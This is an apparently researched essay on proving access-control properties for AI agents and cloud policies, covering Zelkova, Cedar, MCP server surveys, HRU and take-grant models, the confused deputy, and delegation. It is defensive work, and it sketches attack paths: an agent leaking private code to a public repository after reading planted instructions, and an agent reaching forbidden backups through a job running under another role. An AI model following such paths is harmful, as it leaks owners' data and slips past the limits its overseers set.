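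Limits on amounts are the easy case, since solvers handle inequalities well. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026), a vendor's guide, describes a support agent whose "billing:write" scope allows refunds of any size. The guide adds a condition that a refund must not exceed the agent's limit, so with a limit of $50, the policy engine refuses a request for $75. The software around the agent runs this check before requesting a token, so the proof covers only requests that go through that software, and the model has to include any other route to the billing service. The model also needs a running total if the company cares about the sum, because a hundred refunds of $50 would all meet the condition but cost $5,000.

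Sharma and colleagues think that finer scopes can't solve the underlying problem. Combinations of arguments multiply, and some values don't exist when the user gives consent, as in "transfer a quarter of my balance". A $500 ceiling also doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user asked for $100. They propose that each server derive the exact call it should expect from the user's task. In their tests, this allowed all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls, but it adds each server's language model to the trusted base. They are right that a ceiling doesn't specify the user's task, but a checker that runs before the agent has a task has no exact call to compare against. In that case, a proved ceiling of $50 is much better than "may issue refunds".

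### How a restriction gets lost

A restriction can be clear when someone states it but lost by the time a service handles the request. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, trace an instruction to send a particular summary to Alice. The mail system has no permission that specific, so the agent receives a credential that means "may send mail". When the agent uses it, the server checks that the credential is valid. Each step verifies something, but none verifies that the message is the summary or that the recipient is Alice.

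Suppose the agent has three documents and four possible recipients, and each message contains one document and goes to one person. The instruction permits one message, while the credential permits twelve. If the server checks only that the token is valid and not which operation it is for, the agent can also read and delete mail. Wei and Xiong state the general rule in terms of the effects that a set of rules permits:

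```
effects permitted by R  ⊆  effects permitted by the translation of R
```

Here R is the original set of rules, and the translation keeps its permissions but drops any restriction that the next system cannot express. If a dropped restriction had excluded anything, the right-hand side is strictly larger. If every translation preserves the meaning of the rules, by contrast, a chain of systems loses nothing. (They would also have services publish effect contracts, signed statements of what each call can do.)

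Dropping a condition from an allow rule in the model is cautious. But in Wei and Xiong's example, the system drops the condition, and the model may still have it. If the checker works from the rule "send this summary to Alice", it proves facts about one message, while the server accepts twelve. The model now under-approximates what the system allows, although nobody has edited the model.

Datadog found a real instance in an AWS account of the UK's Government Digital Service. The role could read and change every repository stored in that account, including copies of private GitHub repositories. Its trust policy, as written, tested both the subject and the audience. The author had put the two tests in separate blocks with the same name, "StringEquals", inside one larger block. Terraform, the tool that turned this text into the deployed policy, keeps only the last of two entries with the same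 name. The audience test survived and the subject test disappeared:

```
As written:    subject = the infrastructure repository, main branch
               audience = AWS
As deployed:   audience = AWS
```

The service corrected the policy within about a day of the report and found no sign in its logs that anyone had exploited it. It said the copies were only backups, so changing them would not have immediately affected the government's website. A reviewer could have read the source file carefully and approved it, and a checker that took both tests from the source would have proved that only one repository could use the role. Checking the deployed policy avoids this error. It doesn't help with Alice, because her name never reaches the mail server, so the checker can only report what the credential allows.

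### What live tool servers leave open

The presence property, which has so far been true but uninformative, is false on many tool servers. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 candidate addresses, and confirmed 7,973 live MCP servers by starting a connection with each.

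| What the server required | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| An OAuth login | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer database, where anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The 40.55% is therefore the share of servers that anyone could access, many of which held nothing sensitive. The other 59.45% would pass a check that a credential is present, but the survey did not measure how much access each credential gave.

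A model can also record a credential that protects nothing. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 MCP servers and found 380 without OAuth. Some servers that relied on fixed tokens used predictable or empty values. A model that records only whether a server requires a token would pass these servers, although in practice they are as open as servers that require none.

Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. They chose the 119 from the 2,428 by keeping the 1,118 that let new client programs register automatically, then removing duplicates and any they couldn't test from end to end. The most common flaw was also in automatic registration, where 114 of the 119 accepted any return address from an anonymous registrant. Because the sample wasn't random, the result is strong evidence about servers of this type but weaker evidence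 about OAuth servers in general.

Many of these flaws could let someone else obtain a user's token or take over the user's account. They undermine line 1 of the company's model, "holds(x, token) if and only if x = agent", which the proof of property R relied on. The checker assumed that line was true, so it would return the same proof for a server that hands the token to a stranger.

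## What analysers of cloud access policies encode

AWS stores each access policy as structured text and enforces it as written. An analyser can therefore translate that text into a formula, including the conditions that narrow a credential's scope, without needing a hand-written model of what the credential can do. The reliability of its verdict depends on how accurately it translates the policy and how much of a real access decision the policy determines.

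### From a policy to a formula

Suppose the company keeps its backups in an AWS store with two rules, written here in simplified notation:

```
allow  anyone   to read  backups/*        from 11.22.33.0/24
deny   agent-2  to read  backups/keys/*
```

The star matches any run of characters. The expression 11.22.33.0/24 covers the 256 internet addresses whose first 24 bits spell 11.22.33. The formulas have the same form as those for the university course, except that Backes and colleagues also include the request's context, which here is the sender's address *ip*:

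```
A:  a = read  and  r begins with "backups/"
    and  the request has an address  and  the first 24 bits of ip are 11.22.33
D:  p = agent-2  and  a = read  and  r begins with "backups/keys/"
```

Policy:  A and not D
```

"Anyone" places no restriction on *p*, so it adds nothing to A.

Users state a property by writing a second policy that serves as a limit. For example, if reads may come only from the company's wider network, 11.22.0.0/16, the limit allows reads from that network and every other action from anywhere. A solver searches for a request that the backup policy allows and the limit does not. Such a request would have to be a read from an address that begins with 11.22.33 but not with 11.22, which is impossible, so the property holds. Searching in both directions shows whether one policy is more permissive, the two are equivalent, or each allows something the other does not.

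The wildcards make this hard in theory. Backes and colleagues classify the problem as PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory. No known method solves every case quickly. In 2018 neither of the standard solvers behind Zelkova could determine whether any text matches the short pattern `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. No text does, because anything that matches the first pattern also matches the second. AWS added its own solver for such cases, and Zelkova runs all three at once and takes the first answer. Such cases are rare. In a sample of one million checks that had a solution, the new solver was the fastest on 525.

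Zelkova received between a few million and tens of millions of queries a day in 2018. The University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* gives a more recent figure of about one billion calls a day across Amazon to a single solver, cvc5. The two numbers are not directly comparable because the newer one includes calls from products unrelated to permissions.

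### Summarising who has access

The 2018 version of Zelkova returned yes, no or "unknown", and its user had to think of the right question first. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, by Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, describes a method that replaces "is this policy correct?" with "who has access?". The method runs in IAM Access Analyzer, which AWS launched in December 2019 as part of Identity and Access Management (IAM), its permission system. The analyzer produces a short list of findings, and a person decides whether the access described in each one is intended.

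Their example policy has three rules. The first allows requests from networks A and B, and the second allows requests from organisation 2. The third denies requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1. There are far too many possible requests to list, but the policy mentions only two networks and two organisations, so every request falls into one of nine groups:

| | Organisation 1 | Organisation 2 | Any other organisation |
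|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Network B | allowed | refused | refused |
| Any other network | refused | allowed | refused |

Grouping requests by the values that a policy mentions is called predicate abstraction. Reporting all five allowed groups would be accurate but long-winded, and with more fields the number of groups explodes. The "stratified" version starts from the broadest description and narrows it only when necessary:

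1. It tries "any network, any organisation". To keep this description, it needs an allowed request that no narrower description covers, which means one from an unnamed network and an unnamed organisation. The bottom right cell is refused, so it splits the description.
2. It tries each named network and organisation alone. "Network A" stays, because it admits unnamed organisations, and "organisation 2" stays, because it admits unnamed networks. The other two fail.
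3. The only combination left that the accepted findings don't already cover is "network B and organisation 1". This is allowed, so it becomes the third finding.

The search took six queries instead of nine. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues prove that the findings together cover every request the policy allows, and that none is redundant. Each finding also contains at least one allowed request that no narrower finding would include. The list therefore slightly over-approximates what the policy allows. For example, the finding "Organisation 2" includes requests from organisation 2 over network B, which the policy refuses. An exact description would need an "except", and the designers preferred findings that are easy to read.

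Access Analyzer's public and cross-account findings report access from outside a zone of trust to resources inside it. The zone is either one AWS account or all of an organisation's accounts. If the company's agent runs in the same account as the backups, it can have far too much access without causing a finding of this kind. An empty list of these findings means only that the policies on the analysed resources let nobody in from outside the zone.

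### What counts as public

Most customers want to know whether a store is public, but "public" has no obvious formal definition. Few policies literally admit everyone, and a policy that admits every AWS customer is hardly private. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek et al., 2024) explains that AWS needed a definition that fits customers' intuitions, is precise enough to prove, and requires no extra information, so that customers can switch on protection with one click.

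To decide whether a policy is public, AWS's checker removes the access that the policy gives to trusted entities, such as the particular accounts, networks or users it names. Under AWS's definition, the policy is public if any access is left. This works because a policy can name only a few of the trillion possible account numbers.

This reasoning doesn't work for address ranges. A single company may own 16,777,216 addresses (a "/8" block, in which only the first 8 bits are fixed), and a policy that admits them all may be sensible. But the internet's older, 32-bit addresses make up only 256 such blocks, so a policy could list them one by one, each looking like a private network, and admit the whole internet. AWS therefore counts the addresses a policy admits and treats the policy as public if there are more than in one /8 block, a limit it set after talking to customers.

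Solvers are good at finding one solution but bad at counting all of them, so the method divides the addresses into classes that the policy treats alike. It calculates the size of each class by arithmetic and uses the solver only to check whether one representative address from the class can get any request through. In the example from D'Antoni and colleagues, Alice may connect from addresses that begin with 14 or 15, and Bob from those that begin with 20 or 21. A deny rule blocks all addresses that begin with 14.

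| First number of the address | Addresses in the class | Can any request get through? | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16,777,216 | no | 0 |
| 15 | 16,777,216 | yes | 16,777,216 |
| 20 or 21 | 33,554,432 | yes | 33,554,432 |

The total is 50,331,648, so the policy is public. The names Alice and Bob don't change this, because AWS does not assign user names and so can't treat them as trusted. The better of two versions of this method finished within three seconds on all but seven of 700,000 real policies that contained addresses. When time runs out, AWS treats the policy as public, which is safer but can lock out people who should have access.

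A "not public" verdict is consequently compatible with a store that anyone at 16,777,216 addresses can read. The count also ignores who owns them, so a block that an internet provider rents out to strangers passes just as a company's own network does. This seems a fair compromise for a one-click safeguard, but someone whose backups must stay private should check a narrower property. (AWS's storage service once displayed the verdict as a badge, "public" or "not public". In January 2025 AWS revised its explanation to refer to IAM Access Analyzer instead.)

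### Several policies on one request

Several policies can apply to a single AWS request. One may be attached to the resource and another to the role making the request. The organisation may also set limits for all its accounts, and a "permissions boundary" can cap what a particular role may do. Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, and *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows that its results for separate policies do not together give AWS's actual decision.

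In their example, a role called Ace in account 111 wants to read a store called Photo in account 222.

| Case | Policy on Photo | Policy on Ace | Real decision | Does each policy allow Ace when checked alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | allows account 111 | none | refused | no |
| B | none | allows reading Photo | refused | no |
| C | allows account 111 | allows reading Photo | allowed | no |

In case C, the owner of Photo trusts account 111, and account 111 passes the access on to Ace. The policy on Photo doesn't mention Ace, so checking that policy on its own returns "not allowed". A checker that required both policies to allow Ace would report that Ace can't read the photos, when it can. This under-approximation produces a wrong "safe" result. Treating access as possible whenever either policy allows it would get case C right but raise a false alarm in case B.

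The correct model evaluates the policy on Photo twice, once with Ace as the principal and once with account 111:

```
Ace gets in if
    no policy denies the request
    and  the policy on Ace allows it
    and  (the policy on Photo allows Ace  or  the policy on Photo allows account 111)
```

Barnett and colleagues built an analyser around rules like this one, and kept Zelkova for the individual policies. They tested it on about 1,500 generated cases covering the combinations of policy types and the answers each policy could give. Their model agreed with AWS's real authorisation engine on all of them. A third program, which followed AWS's public documentation, missed two edge cases, and AWS changed the documentation as a result. One of the edge cases involved "NotPrincipal", which makes a rule apply to everybody except the principals it lists. AWS now warns customers not to use it in a deny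 rule for roles or users that have a permissions boundary.

Anyone who had carefully built a checker from the old documentation would have encoded those two cases wrongly. AWS could find them because it had the engine to test against, which outsiders lack. In 2025 the new analyser was still an internal service handling about two million requests a week, though Barnett and colleagues were building customer tools on it.

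### Cedar and its proofs

Zelkova's designers had to formalise a language that millions of people were already using, whereas Cedar's designers could keep their language small. A Cedar policy has no general loops and cannot change anything while it runs. The application supplies a schema, which lists the types of user and resource, their attributes, and the actions that apply to each. A validator rejects policies that don't fit the schema, and a symbolic compiler translates those that do into formulas for a solver.

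The main theorem in *Cedar* is that the solver, when comparing two policies, finds no solution if and only if the policies agree on every well-formed input that fits the schema. The "only if" half is soundness and the "if" half is completeness. In 2024 the proof existed on paper, and AWS has since completed it in Lean.

Completeness took some ingenuity because Cedar lets groups contain other groups. For example, a rule might apply only if team A is inside team B and team B is inside team A. This can't happen in real data, but a solver with no constraint against it will return it as a possible case, which is a false alarm. Adding the condition that no team is inside itself would prevent this, but statements about all teams can leave the solver running forever. The compiler therefore imposes the condition only on the entities that the policies refer to, and the designers prove that this is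 enough.

AWS illustrates the benefit with a photo-sharing service. One rule lets people view their own photos and any photo that isn't private. A developer splits it into three tidier rules, one of which forbids access to private photos. The comparison shows that the new version is less permissive, because a forbid rule overrides every permit rule, so owners can no longer see their own private photos.

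The guarantee depends on the schema. According to Cedar's Lean documentation, the compiler assumes well-typed policies and represents the requests and data that conform to the schema. *Cedar* gives an example in which two rules allow the actions "write" and "triage" on a repository, and a developer merges them into one rule for any action *in* that list. The two versions are equivalent until somebody adds a new action to the "write" group in the schema. The merged rule then allows the new action but the original two rules do not, although nobody has edited either version.

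### The link to the running engine

The proofs relate the compiler to a model of Cedar written in Lean, but a separate program makes the real decisions. It is written in Rust, a language better suited to production software. AWS therefore goes too far when it says the proofs ensure that the results "exactly match how your policies will behave in production". In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) report 1,673 lines for the model and 15,693 for the Rust code. They considered proving the Rust code correct directly, but judged the available tools inadequate.

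They connect the two programs by differential random testing. A generator produces random policies, requests and data, and sends them to both programs. If the answers differ, at least one program has a bug. The tests run for six hours a day on each target and usually cover millions of inputs. For parts with no Lean model, such as the parser that reads policy text, the tests check properties of the Rust code alone. For example, printing a policy and reading it back should give the same policy. By early 2024 this had exposed 21 bugs:

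| What the tests checked | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| The Rust and Lean programs make the same access decision | 6 |
| The Rust and Lean validators accept the same policies | 4 |
| A policy survives printing and re-reading | 6 |
| A policy survives automatic reformatting | 2 |
| A policy that passes validation never causes a type error | 3 |

Some of these could have affected access. The Rust engine accepted internet addresses containing octal (base 8) numbers, but the model rejected them. Programs can interpret an address such as 010.0.0.1 differently, so a rule might match the wrong network. The cause was an outside software package, which the team eventually replaced. In another case, the model wrongly rejected a valid way of writing an address. The two programs also computed different lengths for the same text, since length can be counted in bytes, character codes or visible characters.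 The team dropped the length feature from the language before releasing it.

Proof and testing caught different mistakes. Work on the proofs uncovered four bugs in the validator, including one that made it run forever on certain inputs. The random tests had missed that bug because they were extremely unlikely to generate such an input. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that their testing missed. The most worrying was in the Rust version of "in", the operator that checks whether a user belongs to a group, and no generated test triggered it. They also found that more than a third of the conditions from one generator were just "true" or "false", which exercised very little of the code. They wrote another generator to correct this.

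A Cedar verdict therefore combines a proof about the model with strong but incomplete evidence that the engine matches it. Work on extending the proofs continues. Torlak (2026) warns that small encoding mistakes can silently break soundness and are hard to catch by testing alone. *SymCert* presents a Lean framework for building further analyses with proofs attached.

### What stays outside the verdict

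Even if the engine matched its model perfectly, its decisions would still depend on facts the application supplies, such as Juan's group membership. In TinyTodo, the sample to-do application in *Cedar*, a rule lets users do anything to a list they own, so if a bug writes the wrong name in a list's "owner" field, the wrong person gets full control of that list. The same is true when an application uses Cedar to approve an agent's tool calls: wrong facts can lead to wrong decisions.

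The verdict also doesn't cover what happens after a request is allowed. If Cedar let a user get one list and TinyTodo's code mistakenly returned everyone's lists, Cedar's decision would still have been correct. An AWS policy may let an agent put a message in a queue, but it doesn't describe what the program that reads the message does with it. Some permitted requests even give the requester new permissions, for instance by creating a role.

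Finally, data may exist in places that nobody analysed. A flawless analysis of GitHub permissions would not have covered the copies of private repositories that the UK's Government Digital Service kept in AWS.

### Whether simple checks would do

A simpler alternative is to search policies for suspicious patterns, such as a star in place of the principal. In *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec, Kaushik (2022) argued that Zelkova's formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for access policies. Kaushik had built a simplified version of Zelkova and still encouraged people to adopt such tools, with modest expectations.

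Some evidence supports Kaushik. Of the 1,387 policies that Backes, Berrueco and colleagues drew at random from those in use, only 165 had ten or more possible findings. Someone who reads the other 88% carefully, or runs a decent pattern search over them, will probably understand them.

The pattern search fails on policies that look safe. Backes and colleagues compare two policies for a message queue. Both let anyone send a message on condition that it comes from a source called "mytopic", but the second puts the prefix "ForAllValues" before the condition. Zelkova translates them as follows:

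```
First:   the request names a source  and  source = mytopic
Second:  if the request names a source, then source = mytopic
```

A request that names no source satisfies the second condition, so anyone can send messages to that queue. A search for wildcards ("*") that have no condition flags neither policy, and a search for all wildcards flags both. One could add a special case for "ForAllValues", but only after learning about this problem, and the policy language has many features that can combine in similar ways.

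Kaushik also complained that some customers couldn't use Zelkova directly, and that its way of comparing policies made broad requirements hard to express. AWS has since dealt with much of this. Amazon Science's *Custom policy checks help democratize automated reasoning* describes checks that run before a policy takes effect and let a company list critical permissions that its developers must not grant. Kaushik is right that a verification is only as strong as its specification, and the company still has to decide which permissions to list. But where the provider offers an exact check, there is little reason to rely on a pattern search, because the exact check now takes well under a second and requires no expertise in logic.

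The case for building one's own prover is weaker. Stedi wrote one in 2023 to show that its staff could never read customers' data. Besides ignoring conditions, it covers only the policies on roles, not those on resources, although Stedi acknowledges that a resource can be shared with identities outside its account. Stedi nevertheless concludes that its customers "can be assured" that nobody else can reach their data, which the prover can't establish. The prover was still useful. Stedi expected three roles to be able to both read and write any stored object, and the rest to be able to do neither. The prover returned another role as "inconclusive" because it could read every object but not write any.

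## Chains of steps that are each permitted

A checker can be right about every request and still miss what the requests achieve together. The company's agent could leak private code in the way Invariant Labs demonstrated, using two requests that are each permitted. It would read the private repository and then post what it read in the public one.

### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, distinguish a program's permissions from its authority. Its permissions are the actions it may take on things it can access directly. Its authority also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. In their example, Alice may read a system file and Bob may not, but Alice can send Bob messages. If Alice sends him copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file even though he lacks permission.

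Bob's authority depends partly on the permissions and partly on what Alice does with hers. A checker usually has only the permissions to work from, but it can over-approximate Bob's authority by assuming that every program does everything it is permitted to do. Miller and Shapiro describe the possible answers as a reliable "no" or a "maybe". Knowing how Alice behaves gives a tighter estimate. If Alice is a program that only answers whether a given name appears in the file, Bob can test names but can't read the rest.

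Miller and Shapiro think researchers relied too heavily on the pessimistic assumption that all programs are hostile. Formal work had made that assumption for thirty years and had "proved" that certain systems could not withdraw access once somebody had granted it. Meanwhile, programmers were withdrawing access in practice, using a small intermediary program that stopped forwarding requests on command. The criticism is fair for ordinary code, but the pessimistic assumption seems right for the agent itself, because a language model that may follow any instruction it reads has little dependable behaviour to describe formally. The fixed software around the agent can be modelled less pessimistically, provided somebody has checked that it behaves as the formal model describes.

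### Whether a right can ever leak

Some steps change the permissions themselves. The standard model of this comes from *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976). It records the current permissions in an access matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object (such as a file), and a list of rights in each cell. A fixed set of commands changes the matrix. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, carries out a list of operations. An operation can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object.

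Suppose the company's administrator owns the backups, and the system has these two commands:

```
command share(x, y, file)
    if own in (x, file)
    then enter read into (y, file)

command forward(x, y, file)
    if read in (x, file) and talk in (x, y)
    then enter read into (y, file)
```

The administrator wants agent 1 to read the backups and agent 2 not to. Agent 1 has the right "talk" over agent 2. Once the administrator has shared the backups with agent 1, agent 1 meets both conditions of "forward":

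| Can it read the backups? | At the start | After "share" | After "forward" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | no | yes | yes |
| Agent 2 | no | no | yes |

Someone who inspects the matrix after "share" will correctly find that agent 2 can't read the backups. Harrison and colleagues ask instead whether any later sequence of commands can enter the right "read" into a cell that did not contain it. If so, the right can leak. In any useful system owners can share their files, so the answer would nearly always be yes. Harrison and colleagues therefore advise deleting the owner, and anyone the owner trusts, from the matrix before asking the question. With the administrator deleted, agent 1 can still leak the right through "forward".

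Spiessens (2007), in *Patterns of Safe Collaboration*, objects that this makes trust all or nothing. The company trusts its agent to answer questions in public but not to publish private code. But the company can only delete the agent from the matrix, which hides any leak through the agent, or leave it in, which treats the agent as wholly hostile.

No algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. To prove this, Harrison and colleagues build a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, out of an access matrix. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, with one symbol in each, and a head that reads and rewrites one cell at a time. Each cell becomes a subject, and its symbol becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. The subject under the head holds one more right, which stands for the machine's current state. Each instruction becomes a command.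 For example, "in state q, on symbol X, write Y, move left and switch to state p" has this effect:

```
              before       after
subject 1     W            W, p
subject 2     X, q         Y
subject 3     Y            Y
subject 4     Z            Z
```

If the Turing machine's head moves past the last cell, a command creates a new subject. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No program can predict whether this will happen for every Turing machine, so none can answer the safety question for every matrix and set of commands.

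Miller and Shapiro note that people often misread the result to mean that the question can never be settled. Many particular systems can be proved safe, and researchers had found at least three designs for which an algorithm can always settle the question. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in other parts of the 1976 paper, neither of which affects the main theorem. They also doubt its definition of a leak. If an administrator removes an agent's read access and later restores it, this counts as a leak because the right enters a cell that did not contain it a moment before, although the agent has nothing it lacked at the start. They prefer to compare each later matrix with the first one, and show that this version of the question is also undecidable.

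### What it costs to get an answer

Restricting the commands can make the safety question decidable, but every restriction excludes something that real systems do.

| Restriction | Can an algorithm always decide? | What the model can't represent |
|---|---|---|
| Each command performs one operation | yes | creating a file and becoming its owner in one step |
| No command creates anything | yes, but slowly in the worst case | new files, roles or agents |
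| No command deletes or destroys anything | no | withdrawing access |
| Only the rules of the take-grant model | yes, in time proportional to the system's size | a system with other rules |

Harrison and colleagues call systems of the first type "not terribly realistic". Even their simplified version of Unix needs two operations to create a file, one for the file and one for its owner's right. Limiting each command to one operation helps because a new object has no rights when it is created and is indistinguishable from other new objects, so an attacker gains nothing by creating several. The original proof ignored deletions, one of the errors that Tripunitara and Li corrected. For example, if every cell already contains the right in question and no command creates anything, that right can leak only after a command has deleted it somewhere.

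Banning creation is closer to what practical tools do. Shevrin and Margalit's cap on new resources, for instance, keeps the number of possible matrices finite. Every real computer has finite storage, so the question is decidable for all of them in principle, but it can still be hard to answer. Harrison and colleagues prove that without creation the question is PSPACE-complete, as is comparing AWS policies with wildcards.

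The safety question remains undecidable even in systems where rights can be added but never deleted, according to Purdue University's lecture *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

Spiessens instead keeps the realistic system and analyzes an over-approximation of it that is simple enough to decide. This approach looks better for agents, because a company can investigate a false alarm but can't easily notice that its model has no way to create a role.

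### Rights passed by rule, information passed in fact

The take-grant model also dates from 1976. It represents subjects as points and rights as arrows between them. A subject with the "take" right over another can copy that subject's rights, and a subject with the "grant" right over another can pass its own rights to that subject. Subjects can also create new subjects and drop rights they hold. Matt Bishop and Lawrence Snyder called the resulting transfers "de jure" because the system records them. In 1979 they added "de facto" rules for information that moves without changing any subject's recorded rights.

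Spiessens gives four of these rules. In each, A can get information from C through B. An active subject can use its rights on its own initiative, while a passive one, such as a file, only holds what others put in it.

| Rule | Link between A and B | Link between B and C | Who must be active |
|---|---|---|---|
| post | A can read B | C can write to B | A and C |
| pass | B can write to A | B can read C | B |
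| spy | A can read B | B can read C | A and B |
| find | B can write to A | C can write to B | B and C |

Two rules are enough to derive the leak from the company's private repository:

```
stranger can read the public repository
agent can write to the public repository
        so the stranger can learn from the agent            (post)
agent can read the private repository
        so the stranger can learn from the private one      (spy)
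```

The stranger never gains a right over the private repository, so a checker that follows only de jure transfers will report no leak. If the de facto rules are added, the checker will report a leak under the same permissions.

Spiessens observes that under these rules, two groups of subjects stay separate only if every path between them passes through at least two passive subjects in a row. The public repository is only one, so any agent that reads secrets and writes where strangers can look will fail the check, however carefully someone filters its comments. A "safe" verdict covers only information that moves by reading and writing, so it doesn't rule out covert channels, in which programs signal to each other through something not meant for communication, such as how long a task takes.

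### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in the system directory where it was stored, because it kept statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

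An access matrix of the direct permissions looks harmless:

| | User's files | Statistics file | BILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | write | | |
| Compiler | write | write | write |

A checker would correctly prove that no user may write to BILL, but the matrix doesn't record that the user chose the file and the compiler supplied the permission. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler acted partly for the user and partly for the system, but the operating system checked only whether the compiler was allowed to write to the file.

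To show the attack, a model needs a rule for effects as well as permissions:

```
can_cause(x, write, f)  if  can(x, write, f)
can_cause(x, write, f)  if  x names the file for d  and  can(d, write, f)
```

The second line lets the checker derive that a user can cause a write to BILL. The checker would derive the same thing for a compiler that refuses file names outside the user's own directory, unless somebody added that refusal to the model.

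Another solution is for the user to give the program access to a file instead of the file's name. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that both copy a file. The first, `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, gives `cp` two names, so `cp` must be able to open any file the user might have named. In the second, `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens both files first, and `cat` needs access to nothing else. If Tymshare's compiler had required users to open the debugging file themselves, the attempt to open BILL would have failed.

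An agent with a repository token is in the same position as the compiler whenever a stranger's text determines which file the agent opens. Limiting the agent's access to the files for its current task would help, but someone other than the agent would have to choose those files.

### Three edges to the backups

Cloud accounts contain many deputies, because services routinely run under their own roles. Suppose the company's agent is not allowed to read the backup store, but is allowed to start a job, write its code and choose the role it runs under. One of the available roles can read the store.

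```
agent --can start--> job --runs as--> backup role --can read--> store
```

The agent writes code that reads the backups and saves a copy where the agent can open it. Every request satisfies the policy that applies to it. A Zelkova check would correctly show that the agent's policy doesn't allow reading the store, but this only rules out a direct edge from the agent to the store. The agent can still get the backups through the three edges that connect it to the store indirectly.

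A checker can find the path by treating the result for each policy as an edge in a graph and following the edges from the agent. The company can then break the path at any point, most simply by restricting which roles the agent may choose. How useful the path is to an attacker still depends on what the job's code does. If the company had written that code itself, only to count the backups, the agent would learn just a number. A tool that checks only the edges would report the same path in that case as in the original one.

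AWS runs a tool of this kind over its own new services before they launch. Xu, Guo and colleagues, in *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning*, call it Security Invariants. It takes a snapshot of the accounts, uses Zelkova to work out who can access what, and passes the resulting graph to Apache Jena, an open-source reasoning program, which searches for forbidden patterns. One of these is a loop of three roles:

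```
R1 --can act as--> R2 --can act as--> R3 --can add permissions to--> R1
```

R1 is not allowed to edit its own permissions, but it can act as R2, then as R3, and from there make itself an administrator. A tool that checks one resource at a time would not flag any of the three.

In twelve sampled reviews, Security Invariants reported 3,546 findings among roughly three million resources. (The paper's text gives 3.13 million, but its table adds up to 2.68 million.) The engineers who build a service must fix each finding or show why it is harmless. Across a larger sample of 690 reviews, they marked 7.0% of findings as not useful:

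| Reason | Share of all findings |
|---|---|
| Another control already dealt with the risk | 5.2% |
| The resource was only for testing | 1.7% |
| The tool was wrong | 0.1% |

An error rate of 0.1% is low for a search over graphs this large, and it weakens the usual objection that checking combinations produces too many false alarms. But the figures cover more than 100 kinds of check, including simple ones for missing encryption or logs, and Xu and colleagues don't report escalation paths separately. They also don't measure how many real paths the tool missed.

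### Agents that delegate

An agent often splits its task among sub-agents and gives each some of its permissions. The usual rule is that a sub-agent may receive no more than its parent has, which limits each sub-agent but not their total. Suppose an agent may refund up to $100 and creates three sub-agents with a limit of $50 each. All three can stay within their limits and still refund $150 together. To prevent this, the parent must divide the $100 among them, or all three must draw on one shared balance, which is harder to enforce when they act at the same time.

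Permissions can add up in the same way. Suppose the company responds to the leak by splitting its agent into a reader, which can open the private repository but can't post, and a poster, which can post but can't open the repository. The two coordinate through a shared file of notes. The property "no agent can both read private code and post in public" is now true. But by the de facto rules, the poster can learn what is in the repository from the reader through the notes, so the pair can do everything the single agent could.

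A better property would refer to groups. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) propose listing the smallest groups of "trust domains" that can cause a given effect, where a trust domain is a set of components that one party controls or that would fail together. They applied the method to a model of a security product made by their own company. The normal route to a protected action needs five domains to cooperate, but a route that replaces a certificate needs only three. For the reader and poster agents, the smallest group that can publish private code appears to be the two together. But if a hostile instruction can travel from one to the other in the notes, they would fail together, so they form a single trust domain despite the split.

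*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) presents a system that proves properties of delegation chains. A central service, which is ordinary software rather than a language model, signs a token for every delegation and refuses any token whose scope exceeds that of the one before. A model checker tested this rule and five others over 2,744,789 states and found no violation. Patil also argues that two chains that each satisfy the rules will satisfy them together if they share nothing, or share only data that neither can change, because the service judges each chain only by its own tokens.

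That is correct, but it also shows why these rules can't catch the $150. A total across sub-agents isn't a fact about any one chain's tokens, so it would need its own rule. Patil recognises that chains can interfere when they write to the same data, and adds a mechanism that rechecks a chain after another has changed something it uses. Of 50 test scenarios, 45 were safe without this mechanism and all 50 were safe with it. In the five that were unsafe without it, one chain changed a citizen's record while another was relying on it.

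### Protocols that share a bridge

Agents in different organisations communicate through published protocols, and many deployments use more than one. MCP connects agents to tools, while Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents assign tasks to each other. A program called a bridge may pass messages between the two protocols. In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) propose that a property that holds for each protocol separately should still hold when the protocols share a component such as a bridge. They call this principle Composition Safety and report that it mostly fails.

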